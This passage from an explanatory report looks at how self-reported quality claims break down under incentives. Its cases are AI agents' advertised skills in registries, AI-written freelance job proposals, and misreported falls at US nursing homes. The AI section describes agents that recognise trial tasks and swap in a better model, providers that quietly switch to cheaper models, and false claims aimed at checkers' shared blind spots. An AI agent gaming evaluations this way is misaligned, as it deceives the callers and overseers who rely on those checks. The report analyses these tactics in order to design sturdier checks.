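or about 61%. Each helper's description could be perfectly accurate, and the agent at the top would still be misled if it assumed 85% for the whole chain. With five agents that are each right 55% of the time, the chain succeeds only 5% of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. The chain succeeds 85% of the time if all three helpers fail on the same difficult contracts, and 55% of the time if their errors never coincide. The 61% figure, which assumes independence, lies between these limits.

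Checking each step makes the whole chain more likely to be right. If a check catches half of each helper's errors and the helper then corrects them, each step is right 92.5% of the time and the whole chain is right about 79% of the time. The correction matters as much as the check, because an error that someone finds but cannot fix still leaves the contract without a valid review.

### Evidence attached to claims

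Mittal proposes replacing the plain statement of a skill with something more like a nutrition label. For example, an agent might advertise that it summarises contract clauses correctly 91% of the time on a named test, and give the test's size and date. It would also disclose that its accuracy falls for texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and that the claim applies to one version of the agent for 30 days.

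A number alone is as easy to invent as the claim of 100,000 users. Mittal suggests putting these details in MCP's annotations, but applications must distrust annotations by default, so the details help only if a caller can check the evidence behind them.

Genuine test results can also mislead. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 85% and its provider tests it on 100 tasks. Chance gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the provider runs the test 20 times with fresh tasks and publishes the best result, it will report about 92% on average. Anyone who repeats the published test on the same tasks will probably get a similar figure. This is the regressional effect, caused here by the provider's choice of which result to publish. A registry can prevent it by choosing the test tasks itself or by requiring providers to register each test before they run it.

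The label also goes out of date when the provider changes the model behind the agent. Mittal would invalidate the old evidence whenever the version number changes. This rule doesn't catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model without changing the number, so someone has to repeat the tests at unpredictable times.

### Trial tasks and outside testers

A caller can test an agent directly by giving it a task whose answer the caller already knows. Mittal says this takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task, but by his own figures one call is not enough. An unreliable agent passes a single trial 55% of the time and a reliable one 92% of the time, so a caller that initially thought an agent equally likely to be reliable or unreliable would be only 63% sure it was reliable after it passed.

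Ten trials work much better. If the pass mark is eight, a reliable agent passes about 96% of the time and an unreliable one about 10%. But an unreliable provider that can return under a new name will pass after ten attempts on average. Those attempts take about 100 trial tasks, which cost it about $10 at 10 cents each. If it then earns an extra 37 cents per job by posing as reliable, it recovers the $10 after about 27 jobs.

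By that time the agent will have failed about 12 jobs, compared with about 2 for a reliable agent, so a caller that keeps a record will have noticed. The test keeps out most bad agents, and callers can identify the rest from their records. Neither works well if a provider can easily discard its identity, as Mittal concedes. Trial tasks also have to look like ordinary work, because a provider that recognises a trial can use its best model for that task alone. Su notes that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games it.

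It would be wasteful for every caller to run ten trials on every agent. Under attestation, an independent tester runs the trials once and publishes a signed result for all callers. Because the tester may be careless or in the provider's pay, Mittal proposes that it publish the tasks, the random settings and the full transcript in a permanent public log, so that others can rerun the test. The tester could also put down a deposit, which would go to a harmed caller if a rerun showed that the tester had inflated the result.

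Callers would also compare testers' figures with their own results and give less weight to testers that are regularly too generous. Mittal admits that a provider and a tester can still profit from colluding until callers have seen enough results. Rerunning a test exposes invented figures but not a biased choice of tasks. If the tasks must stay secret so that providers can't prepare for them, outsiders can't rerun the test, and callers have to trust the tester again.

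Faghih and colleagues prefer records of how a tool has performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such records avoid artificial tests, but popularity can distort them. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among six AI models and updated their preferences only when they learned whether an answer was correct. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored almost the same on the full set of questions (27.7 and 27.6), yet DeepSeek received 21.0% of the queries and Llama 14.4%. Early luck probably explains part of this difference, since users return to a model that has answered correctly and learn little about the others. A registry should therefore publish each agent's success rate and the number of tasks it is based on, rather than rank agents by use.

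### Several checks on one claim

Any single check will miss some false claims, so a registry may want to combine several. Su gives a bound for this. If check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, and the checks are independent, the share of false claims that escape all of them is the product

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K).

Three checks that each catch half of all false claims let through 12.5% of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). One check that catches 87.5% would do equally well, but three mediocre checks may be easier to build.

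On average, 12.5% of false claims pass all three checks, so the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many false claims are submitted. If 20 of 100 claims are false, an average of 2.5 get through, or about 3% of those accepted. If 80 are false, an average of 10 get through with the 20 true ones, and a third of the accepted claims are false. A registry that attracts many bad providers needs stronger checks to reach the same standard. These figures assume that no check rejects a true claim. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, about 14% of honest providers fail at least one of the three.

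Checks can also deter false claims if getting caught carries a penalty. A provider with a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection loses on average if the penalty is more than a seventh of what it would gain by lying. With a single check that catches half of false claims, the penalty would have to exceed the gain.

All this depends on the checkers' errors being independent. Suppose three language models check each claim, and all three catch the same half of the false claims. Each model catches 50%, as before, but together they also catch only 50%. In a more realistic, intermediate case, half of the false claims are easy and each checker catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker catches only 10%.

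| Number of checks | Independent | Easy and hard claims | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% escape | 50% escape | 50% escape |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% | 50% |

Each checker has the same average success rate in all three columns, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the difference. A registry has to run them all on the same set of known false claims and count the claims that every checker misses.

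Providers can make the problem worse by learning what the checkers miss. If a provider limits its false claims to a kind that no checker catches, they all get through, and penalties don't deter the provider because it never receives one.

Mittal expects agents with similar training data and prompts to fail on the same inputs. Using models from different companies may not be enough, since reviewers in the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues overrated even patches written by another company's model. Different kinds of evidence are more likely to fail separately. A registry could run an agent's code against tests, have a person inspect a random sample of its work, and collect the results that callers later observe. Su points out that each kind has its own weakness, since a test may be too narrow and a provider's software can falsify a log of the agent's actions. He adds that the bound also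 fails if an agent can influence which check it faces, so the registry should choose the check at random after the agent finishes its work.

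## Job applications on a freelance platform after generative AI

A provider can write a false description for a registry as easily as a true one. Job applications used to be different because a freelancer who wanted to show that she understood a job had to spend time reading the advertisement and writing about it. Since late 2022, widely available language models have been able to do this for her in seconds.

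### A signal that only good workers can afford

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals quality because of what it costs. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out when such a signal is informative. In its example, one worker is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. An amount y of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2, counting effort as well as money.

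Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive worker gets it. The employer's belief that education marks the better worker is then correct, even if she learned nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect, while both workers would meet a lower one and neither would meet a higher one. Mittal's credential for AI agents, which costs more to fake than to earn, relies on the same difference in cost.

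If a new technology cuts the cost of education by 90%, the 1.5 units cost the weaker worker 0.15 and the stronger one 0.075. Both workers get them, so the employer can no longer use education to tell the two apart. He could restore the signal by requiring 15 units, but only if the scale goes that high and education still costs the weaker worker more. Job applications may not meet these conditions, because an application can't be more than fully tailored to a job and a writing tool may cost everyone the same.

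Losing a signal doesn't always make workers worse off. If the two types are equally common and nobody can signal, competition sets everyone's pay at 1.5. With the requirement of 1.5 units of education, less productive workers get 1 and more productive workers keep 1.25 after paying for it, so both types would be better off without the signal.

### Tailored applications at Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com added its own AI tool, which drafts a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

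To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The researchers gave the job-specific criteria double weight and put the total on a scale from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. In a small check, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

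The measure of effort was the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT this averaged about a minute and a half, so even then the signal took little time to send. But most applications fail, and a worker who applied for 40 jobs would have spent about an hour on them.

In this period, the most tailored proposals won jobs at nearly four times the average rate. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it was usually more tailored. Workers who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers used tailoring as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of ability.

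### The signal after the writing tools arrived

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data, which begin in late March 2024. The second and third rows show the price cut that would improve a worker's chances as much as a proposal or reputation that is better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between applicants. These two rows cover only applications that the employer probably saw.

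| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut equivalent to a better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Extra chance of five-star completion with 3 more points of tailoring | 5 percentage points | None |
| Extra chance of five-star completion with twice the time spent | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

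Proposals written with the platform's tool had an average score of 11.9, which few workers had reached on their own. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent longer on their proposals had lower scores. A language model may favour text written by another language model, but simpler measures of how closely a proposal matched the job post showed the same pattern.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer indicated who would do good work. The time a worker spent still predicted this nearly as well as before, but employers can't see that time. Employers seem to have noticed the change quickly. A three-point advantage in tailoring had raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%, but the effect began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool.

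This is mainly a causal Goodhart failure, because the tool raises the score without changing the worker. Workers are neither misjudging their own quality nor inflating it. A proposal can be fluent, specific and true, yet contain no information about the person who submitted it. Penalties for false claims would therefore not make proposals informative again.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Employers rate only the workers they hire, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and a larger share came from workers who had never won a job on the platform. The link between tailoring and good work disappeared, and the change is too large to be chance, but the data can't show that writing tools caused all of it.

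### A simulated market without the signal

To estimate how losing the signal affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each worker chooses a price and how much time to spend on the proposal. They assume that more able workers find it easier to put in effort, so they infer high ability from long writing times, after allowing for how much a better proposal would raise the chance of being hired. They then removed the proposals from the model and let workers compete on price, with employers seeing only reputation, country and time of arrival.

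In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers also tend to need higher pay, which puts them at a disadvantage when price matters more. The hiring rate fell most, by 24%, for able workers with the highest costs.

The combined gain of workers and employers fell by only 1%. Wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gain from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for less able workers.

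These results depend on how the model defines ability, since nobody observed ability directly. An excellent programmer who writes hasty proposals would count as less able. The simulation also assumes that proposals carry no information and that employers have no new way to check workers. Real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024 and could interview applicants.

In the platform's records, the share of jobs that led to a hire was only 3% lower after ChatGPT than before, and the completion rate was only 1% lower. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the decline in the simulation, but bids in general fell by about as much. AI may also have helped workers write better code, which could hide some of the damage from poorer hiring. The simulation excludes any such effect to isolate the loss of the signal.

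### Who benefits from help with writing

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the platform's writing tool made cover letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback. Workers who had written poorly before improved the most.

The market as a whole can still lose. If one of ten equal applicants gets a tool that doubles her odds against each rival, her chance of getting the job rises from 10% to 18%. If all ten get the tool, each has a 10% chance again, and the employer knows less about them.

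The benefit may also depend on which part of an application improves. Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The models mostly improved standard passages, which had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly, but this helps a skilled writer only if recruiters can tell who wrote the letter.

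The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from a 2025 study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hiring. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this result contradicts the signalling account. The results may differ because clearer writing can help an employer understand an applicant's experience, whereas a tailored proposal is useful mainly as proof of effort. On Freelancer.com, employers paid for tailoring but showed no clear willingness to pay for a proposal's general qualities, such as good English. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to improve matching in less crowded markets, where workers can use it to explain what kind of job they want.

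A platform could also charge a fee for each application, now that writing one takes little effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect platforms to respond to floods of AI-written content with fees or limits on posting. A fee would reduce the number of applications, but it costs weak and strong applicants the same. By Spence's reasoning, it separates them only if strong applicants expect to gain more from applying, for example because clients pay only for satisfactory work and strong applicants are more likely to deliver it.

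Employers can instead ask for evidence that a writing tool can't supply. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Such a trial works as a small audit and costs the employer about $11 on a typical job in the study, plus the time needed to judge the result. Trying out all 63 applicants would cost several times as much as the job, so the employer still needs a way to choose whom to try.

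### Ratings from past employers

Employers on Freelancer.com put more weight on reputation as tailored applications became less informative. Reputation is based largely on ratings from people who have seen the worker's results, so better writing doesn't directly raise it, though ratings can also become less informative.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate each completed job from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Because ratings can't exceed five stars, the increase made it harder to tell good workers from mediocre ones. Average ratings also rose in four other online markets, including one for home rentals.

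Better work could explain some of the increase in star ratings. To separate improvement from inflation, Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. Comments became more favourable, but stars rose much faster, and the researchers attribute more than half of the increase over six years to lower standards. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

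The platform also began asking employers for a private opinion of the worker, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said they probably or definitely would not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said they definitely would not, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Over nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

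Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. An employer may fear an angry reply or not want to damage the worker's prospects. This reluctance grows as ratings rise. In early 2007, four stars was above average, but by 2016 it was well below average and could keep a worker from getting future jobs. Employers therefore gave four stars less often, which raised the average and made a four-star rating even more damaging.

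After ten months, the platform began publishing each worker's average private score, which combined several employers' answers so that the worker usually couldn't tell who had said what. The private scores began to rise at once, while the written comments changed little. Employers' reluctance to harm the worker explains this better than fear of retaliation, because the employers remained largely anonymous.

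The exaggeration here comes from the employer, who gains no work from it and often knows that the rating is too generous. Workers therefore lose direct control over the score when someone else gives it, but using the score to allocate jobs still creates pressure to inflate it. A platform can get more honest answers from employers by keeping them private, but then other employers can't use them.

Rating inflation also complicates the Freelancer.com results, which used five-star completion as the measure of good work. If employers there are equally generous, a good deal of five-star work is mediocre. But reputation and time spent still predicted five-star completion in 2024, so the rating still carried some information, and inflation alone is unlikely to explain why tailoring stopped predicting it.

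### AI agents hired on price and reputation

In *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a freelance platform on which AI agents compete for jobs. Each agent has hidden skills, and in every round it either bids for work or trains to improve a skill. The platform awards jobs by price and reputation, and calculates reputation from how well the agent did its earlier jobs. Unlike the coding agents in MarketBench, these agents never state a probability of success.

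With self-reports removed, how well the market worked still depended on its other rules. When agents could see the winning prices, they undercut each other, and winning bids fell to 61% of the job's budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. They also tended to train less. Paying agents according to how well they did the job, instead of a flat fee, raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. A flat fee gave agents more reason to rely on their existing reputation. The effects on prices and client benefit held up when the researchers changed how the market worked, but the effect on training was less consistent.

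Reputation can also concentrate work among a few AI agents. Because agents can do several jobs at once, those with the best records can take a large share of the market and leave others few chances to build a record. A greater variety of jobs reduced this inequality by letting agents specialise.

A high reputation was not enough to win work, however. In one set of markets, agents that used a simple rule to bid for the best-paid jobs had the highest average reputation, 3.36, but won only 3.2% of the work each. The most successful agents had an average reputation of 2.83 and won 14.3% each. These averages may not be comparable, because an agent's reputation changes only when it completes jobs, and the first group completed few.

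The simulation can't show whether reputations would inflate as they did among human employers, because a program updates them from each agent's performance and no client decides whether to give a bad rating. Chiu and colleagues also left out collusion and attempts to manipulate feedback.

The most successful agents had instructions to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. In a separate test, agents told to assess themselves won an average of 14.8% of the market, compared with 10.2% for the others. An agent might conclude from several lost bids that it was less competitive than its rating suggested. Agents used these assessments only to choose their own bids and training, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. When pay depends on performance, an agent that overrates itself wastes bids on jobs it does badly and earns less from the ones it wins.

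## Nursing homes that report their own quality measures

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two largest public health insurance schemes in the United States, has publicly rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. A year earlier, a senator had asked at a hearing why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. The country has about 15,000 nursing homes, and each supplies much of the data behind its own rating.

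Families, doctors and insurers use the star ratings, and patients shift toward higher-rated homes. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) cites a study by Werner and colleagues in which one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings appeared, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

### Where the figures come from

The rating has three parts: health inspections, staffing and quality measures. As of 2026, they draw on these sources.

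| Part of the rating | Source of the figures |
|---|---|
| Health inspections | Visits by state inspectors, including visits after complaints |
| Staffing (six measures) | Payroll records that the home submits every quarter |
| Five quality measures | Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals and others send to the government |
| Nine quality measures | Assessments of residents by the home's own staff |
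| Long-stay residents on antipsychotic drugs | Staff assessments checked against claims |

CMS starts with the inspections, which are unannounced and happen about once a year. Inspectors spend several days in the home and give it points for each failing, with more points for serious or widespread ones. Since July 2025 CMS has counted only the two latest standard inspections because a backlog had left some older ones badly out of date, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). Under CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), the best 10% of homes in each state get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest divide evenly among two, three and four.

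The ratings for staffing and quality measures adjust the inspection rating. Five stars in either one add a star to the overall rating, and one star in either removes a star. A home with three stars from inspectors can therefore reach five overall by earning five stars in both.

Staff assess each resident on arrival, every three months and at discharge. The measures based on these assessments cover falls with major injury, pressure ulcers, urinary infections, catheters and how well residents move and look after themselves. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) lists ten such measures. CMS began adding claims data to one of them in January 2026, but the other nine are still based only on the home's own assessments.

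### Rising stars in California

Han and colleagues studied 1,219 California nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes reported their own staffing as well as their own quality measures. The share with four or five stars rose from about 40% to 60% for quality measures and from 35% to 55% overall. Inspection stars stayed flat, but that contrast proves little because CMS grades inspections on a curve, which keeps the distribution of stars fixed however much care improves.

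The homes had a financial reason to want more stars. Three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, while five-star homes made $16.88. For a full home with 87 beds, the average size in the study, the difference comes to about $200,000 a year. Some of that difference may reflect better management rather than the stars.

Self-reported stars had a slightly negative correlation (−0.094) with the next year's inspection stars, although later inspections should have gone better if homes had really improved. Han and colleagues also counted complaints to the state. Among homes with the same inspection stars, those whose own figures had lifted their overall rating drew about as many complaints as the rest, except at the four-star inspection level. Complaint numbers did differ between homes that had the same overall rating but different inspection stars. This test favours the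 inspection rating, which already counts failings that complaint investigations confirm.

To estimate how many homes inflated their figures, the researchers picked out records that looked honest because the home had gained no star from its own figures and had few complaints. They used these to predict the highest rating each remaining home could plausibly get, given its size, ownership and similar traits. Of 3,033 suspect records, each covering one home in one year, 184 (6%) had ratings above the prediction. With a looser threshold, the share was 12.5%. The published version, *Winning at All Costs* (2018), put the figure at 6% to 8.5% of the homes, according to the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive.

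These percentages are weak evidence and could be too high or too low. The model has no data on which reports were false, so it would flag an unusually good home that had earned its extra stars and miss a home that inflated its figures but stayed within the predicted range.

Between 2017 and 2019, inspectors cited about 5,700 nursing homes, more than a third of the total, for misreporting data on residents' wellbeing, according to a 2021 *New York Times* investigation summarised by the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2021). Nearly 800 of them had high overall ratings. Even after the citations, federal auditors did not look more closely at the other data these homes had submitted. Because a citation can concern a careless entry, the count is better evidence of how common errors are than of how many homes cheat.

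### Falls in hospital bills

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2019), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked nursing homes' reports of these falls against hospitals' Medicare bills. A hospital bills Medicare when it treats a resident for an injury such as a broken hip, and it gains nothing from the nursing home's star rating.

Researchers found 150,828 falls with major injury among nursing home residents between 2011 and 2015. They counted a fall only if the resident went from the home to the hospital and then returned to the same home, so the staff had a good opportunity to learn what had happened. The homes had reported 57.5% of these falls as major injuries.

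The published fall rates also did little to distinguish homes with many falls from homes with few. Their correlation with rates based on hospital bills was 0.22. According to the bills, the fifth of homes with the most falls had a rate about 5.5 times that of the fifth with the fewest, but their published rate was only 1.6 times as high. Part of this gap is due to differences in which residents each rate covers and to chance, since most homes have no more than a few such falls a year. The two rates would therefore differ somewhat even with perfect reporting.

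The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services repeated the exercise with newer data in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), which examined 42,236 falls that put residents in hospital between July 2022 and June 2023. Homes had not reported 18,369 of them. One five-star home in New York had reported 3 of its 13 falls, and its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

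Homes with the lowest published fall rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about a third for homes with the highest rates. HHS OIG concludes that this underreporting probably causes the low rates. Some pattern like this would appear even if every omission were accidental, because a home that forgets to report more falls ends up with a lower rate. Either way, a family that chooses a home for its low fall rate may end up with one that keeps poor records.

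### Concealment or poor records

HHS OIG did not determine why homes left falls out. Sanghavi and colleagues' data contain some clues, because the assessment form has several questions about falls. For each question, the table gives the share of falls found in hospital bills that homes recorded. The table's second and third figures combine the researchers' results for separate groups of residents.

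| Question on the form | Share recorded |
|---|---|
| Did the resident fall in the month before admission? | 94% |
| Did the resident fall two to six months before admission? | 41% |
| Did the resident fall during the stay? | 77% |
| Did a fall during the stay cause a major injury? | 57.5% |

Homes recorded recent falls that happened elsewhere far more reliably than falls in their own care, although they had to learn about the outside falls from families and medical records. The gap looks like concealment, but careful admission paperwork may explain the 94%, because homes missed most of the older falls, for which nobody would have blamed them.

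For almost half of the missing major injuries, the home recorded that the resident had a fall but not a major injury. Staff may not know that a hip is broken when the ambulance leaves, but they have 14 days to complete the discharge form and can correct it later. A home that leaves the entry unchanged is therefore either careless or willing to leave it wrong.

Financial incentives seem to affect reporting somewhat. In HHS OIG's data, for-profit homes left out 45% of falls, compared with 39% for nonprofit homes and 33% for government homes. The share left out varied more by location, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. HHS OIG suggests that some states may train or inspect homes better.

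Two further results are hard to explain if homes leave out falls only to earn more stars. Five-star and one-star homes left out nearly the same share of falls, 45% and 43%. Homes also left out 54% of falls among residents who stayed up to 100 days, but only 27% among those who stayed longer, even though only long-stay falls count towards the stars. CMS publishes a separate fall rate for shorter Medicare stays, so homes have some reason to hide those falls too. Sanghavi suggested in UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* that staff may know long-stay residents better, or take the long-stay measure more seriously because it counts towards the stars.

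An earlier audit also points to poor records. In 2014 CMS compared assessments with medical records at 25 homes that had volunteered. In 26% of the assessments it reviewed, the two differed on whether the resident had suffered a major injury from a fall. Homes that expected an audit to lower their star ratings probably would not have volunteered.

### Payroll records in place of the homes' statements

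CMS had more success with staffing. Homes used to report their staffing levels around the time of the annual inspection. Sanghavi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski that compared these reports with payroll data and found discrepancies and signs of manipulation around inspections.

CMS began basing its staffing stars on payroll data in 2018. A home now submits the hours each employee worked on each day of the quarter, so a few extra shifts during inspection week barely change its average. To report a nurse who doesn't exist, a home would need an employee number and hours that match its pay records. CMS also calculates staff turnover itself, and counts employees as having left once they have gone 60 days without working, whatever leaving date the home gives.

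Homes still report their own payroll data, and under the early rules a home with high turnover could score higher if its turnover data were missing or invalid. In that case, CMS scaled up the home's score on the remaining measures. Suppose a home earned 200 of the 250 points for staffing levels but only the minimum 20 of the 130 points for turnover. Its total of 220 points was worth three stars in 2023. If its turnover data were invalid, CMS scaled the 200 points up to 304, which was worth four stars. Since April 2024, CMS has given homes with missing or erroneous data the minimum points for turnover, which removes the advantage.

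Other rules penalise bad data directly. A home gets one star for staffing that quarter if it submits no staffing data or reports four or more days without a registered nurse. It gets one star for three months if it ignores an audit or if its reported hours differ significantly from those the auditors can verify.

Self-reports also affect the staffing stars indirectly, because CMS adjusts staffing hours for how much care residents need, based on the homes' own assessments. A home that made its residents look healthier would get more credit for the same staff. But the assessments also help determine what Medicare and Medicaid pay, which gives homes a reason to make residents look sicker. These incentives may not cancel out.

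### Schizophrenia diagnoses and rising thresholds

CMS has tried for more than a decade to reduce the unnecessary use of antipsychotic drugs, which can sedate residents and sometimes kill them. Its quality measure for antipsychotic use leaves out residents with schizophrenia, who may need the drugs. A home can therefore improve its figure either by prescribing less or by recording more residents as having schizophrenia.

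Suppose 20 of a home's 100 long-stay residents take antipsychotics. If the home wrongly records schizophrenia for five of them, the measure excludes those five and counts 15 residents out of 95. The rate falls from 20% to 15.8%, though no one's treatment has changed.

In January 2023 CMS began auditing these diagnoses. A home with inaccurate records drops to one star for quality measures for six months, which lowers its overall rating by a star. In January 2026 CMS also began checking the diagnoses against claims and using claims to find prescriptions missing from the assessments. CMS expected the change to raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%.

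Misreporting accounts for only part of that increase. The assessment covers drugs taken in the previous seven days, so an accurate form can omit a prescription from another week. The new method also wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and CMS corrected the measure in April 2026, as the nursing home association AHCA/NCAL reported in *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*.

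CMS also raises the thresholds for quality stars every six months by half of the recent average improvement in scores, most recently in July 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. This limits the upward drift that Han and colleagues saw, but the thresholds rise whether care has improved or homes have inflated their scores. Suppose half the homes inflate their scores by 80 points and the rest report honestly. The average rises by 40 points and the threshold by 20, so the inflating homes still gain 60 points relative to the threshold, while the honest ones lose 20. Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy has the same problem when people exaggerate by different amounts.

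### Adding hospital claims to the falls measure

For falls, CMS is combining audits with claims. Its auditors check selected homes' assessments against the homes' medical records, which can expose a fall that staff noted in the records but left off the assessment, but not one that nobody wrote down.

CMS can use claims to find major fall injuries that nursing homes don't report. In 2025 an expert panel split evenly between two ways of doing this. Under the narrower design, CMS would add a major injury from the claims only when the home had already reported a fall. Under the broader one, it would also count falls that appeared only in the claims.

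In Sanghavi and colleagues' data, the narrower design would have raised the share of major injuries counted from 57.5% to at most 77%. It would also give a dishonest home a reason to omit a fall entirely, since understating the injury would no longer work. According to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026), the specifications CMS released in November 2025 use both sources to identify falls as well as injuries, which suggests the broader design.

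The broader design works whether a home is careless or dishonest. But claims cover only injuries that someone outside the home treats and bills for. A home could still keep its rate down by handling a fall in-house or by delaying a resident's transfer to hospital, and the delay would be worse for the resident than a false form.

From 2027, Medicare payments to nursing homes will depend partly on their long-stay fall rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists its recommendations on the accuracy of fall reports and other quality measures as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

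### Whether misreporting moved elsewhere

After payroll records made staffing harder to inflate, homes might have started inflating the measures they still reported themselves. None of these studies followed the same homes before and after the change, but the two studies of falls allow a rough comparison.

| Falls with major injury that homes left out | 2011–2015 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-stay residents | 37% | 27% |
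| Short-stay residents | 53% | 54% |
| All residents | 42.5% | 43% |

Homes seem to have left out fewer of the long-stay falls that count towards the stars. If they had shifted their efforts to falls, they should have left out more. The overall figure hardly changed because short-stay residents, whose falls homes report less often, made up a much larger share of the second study. That study also included residents who never returned to the home and defined a long stay differently, so the 10-point improvement may be partly due to the change in method. After allowing for differences between residents and homes, Sanghavi and colleagues found that reporting of long-stay falls had already improved by about 4 points between 2011 and 2015.

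Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, later extended the comparison to pressure ulcers. Homes that reported more of their long-stay residents' falls tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News. Some homes may underreport whichever problem is easiest to hide. The mix of residents could also explain the pattern, since fall rates were higher among white residents and ulcer rates were higher among Black residents.

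The clearest case of displacement is within the antipsychotic measure, where a home could lower its figure as effectively by recording false diagnoses as by prescribing fewer drugs. But CMS's new national rate doesn't show how much of the earlier fall in reported drug use was real.

### What the stars still tell families

The overall rating can be useful even though some of its parts are unreliable. Healthier patients may choose better-rated homes, which would make those homes look better than they are. To avoid this bias, Cornell, Grabowski, Norton and Rahman, in *Do report cards predict future quality?* (2019), used changes over time in how far patients lived from homes with different ratings. Patients who went to higher-rated homes because of these changes had better outcomes. Inspection scores, which homes don't report themselves, may account for much of the rating's usefulness.

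The stars are much less useful to a family worried about falls. In Sanghavi and colleagues' data, the fifth of homes with the most falls averaged 3.4 stars overall, and the fifth with the fewest averaged 3.2. Both groups averaged more than four stars for quality measures. In *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, CMS advises visiting a home before choosing it and considering a nearby home over a higher-rated one far away, because family visits can improve a resident's care.
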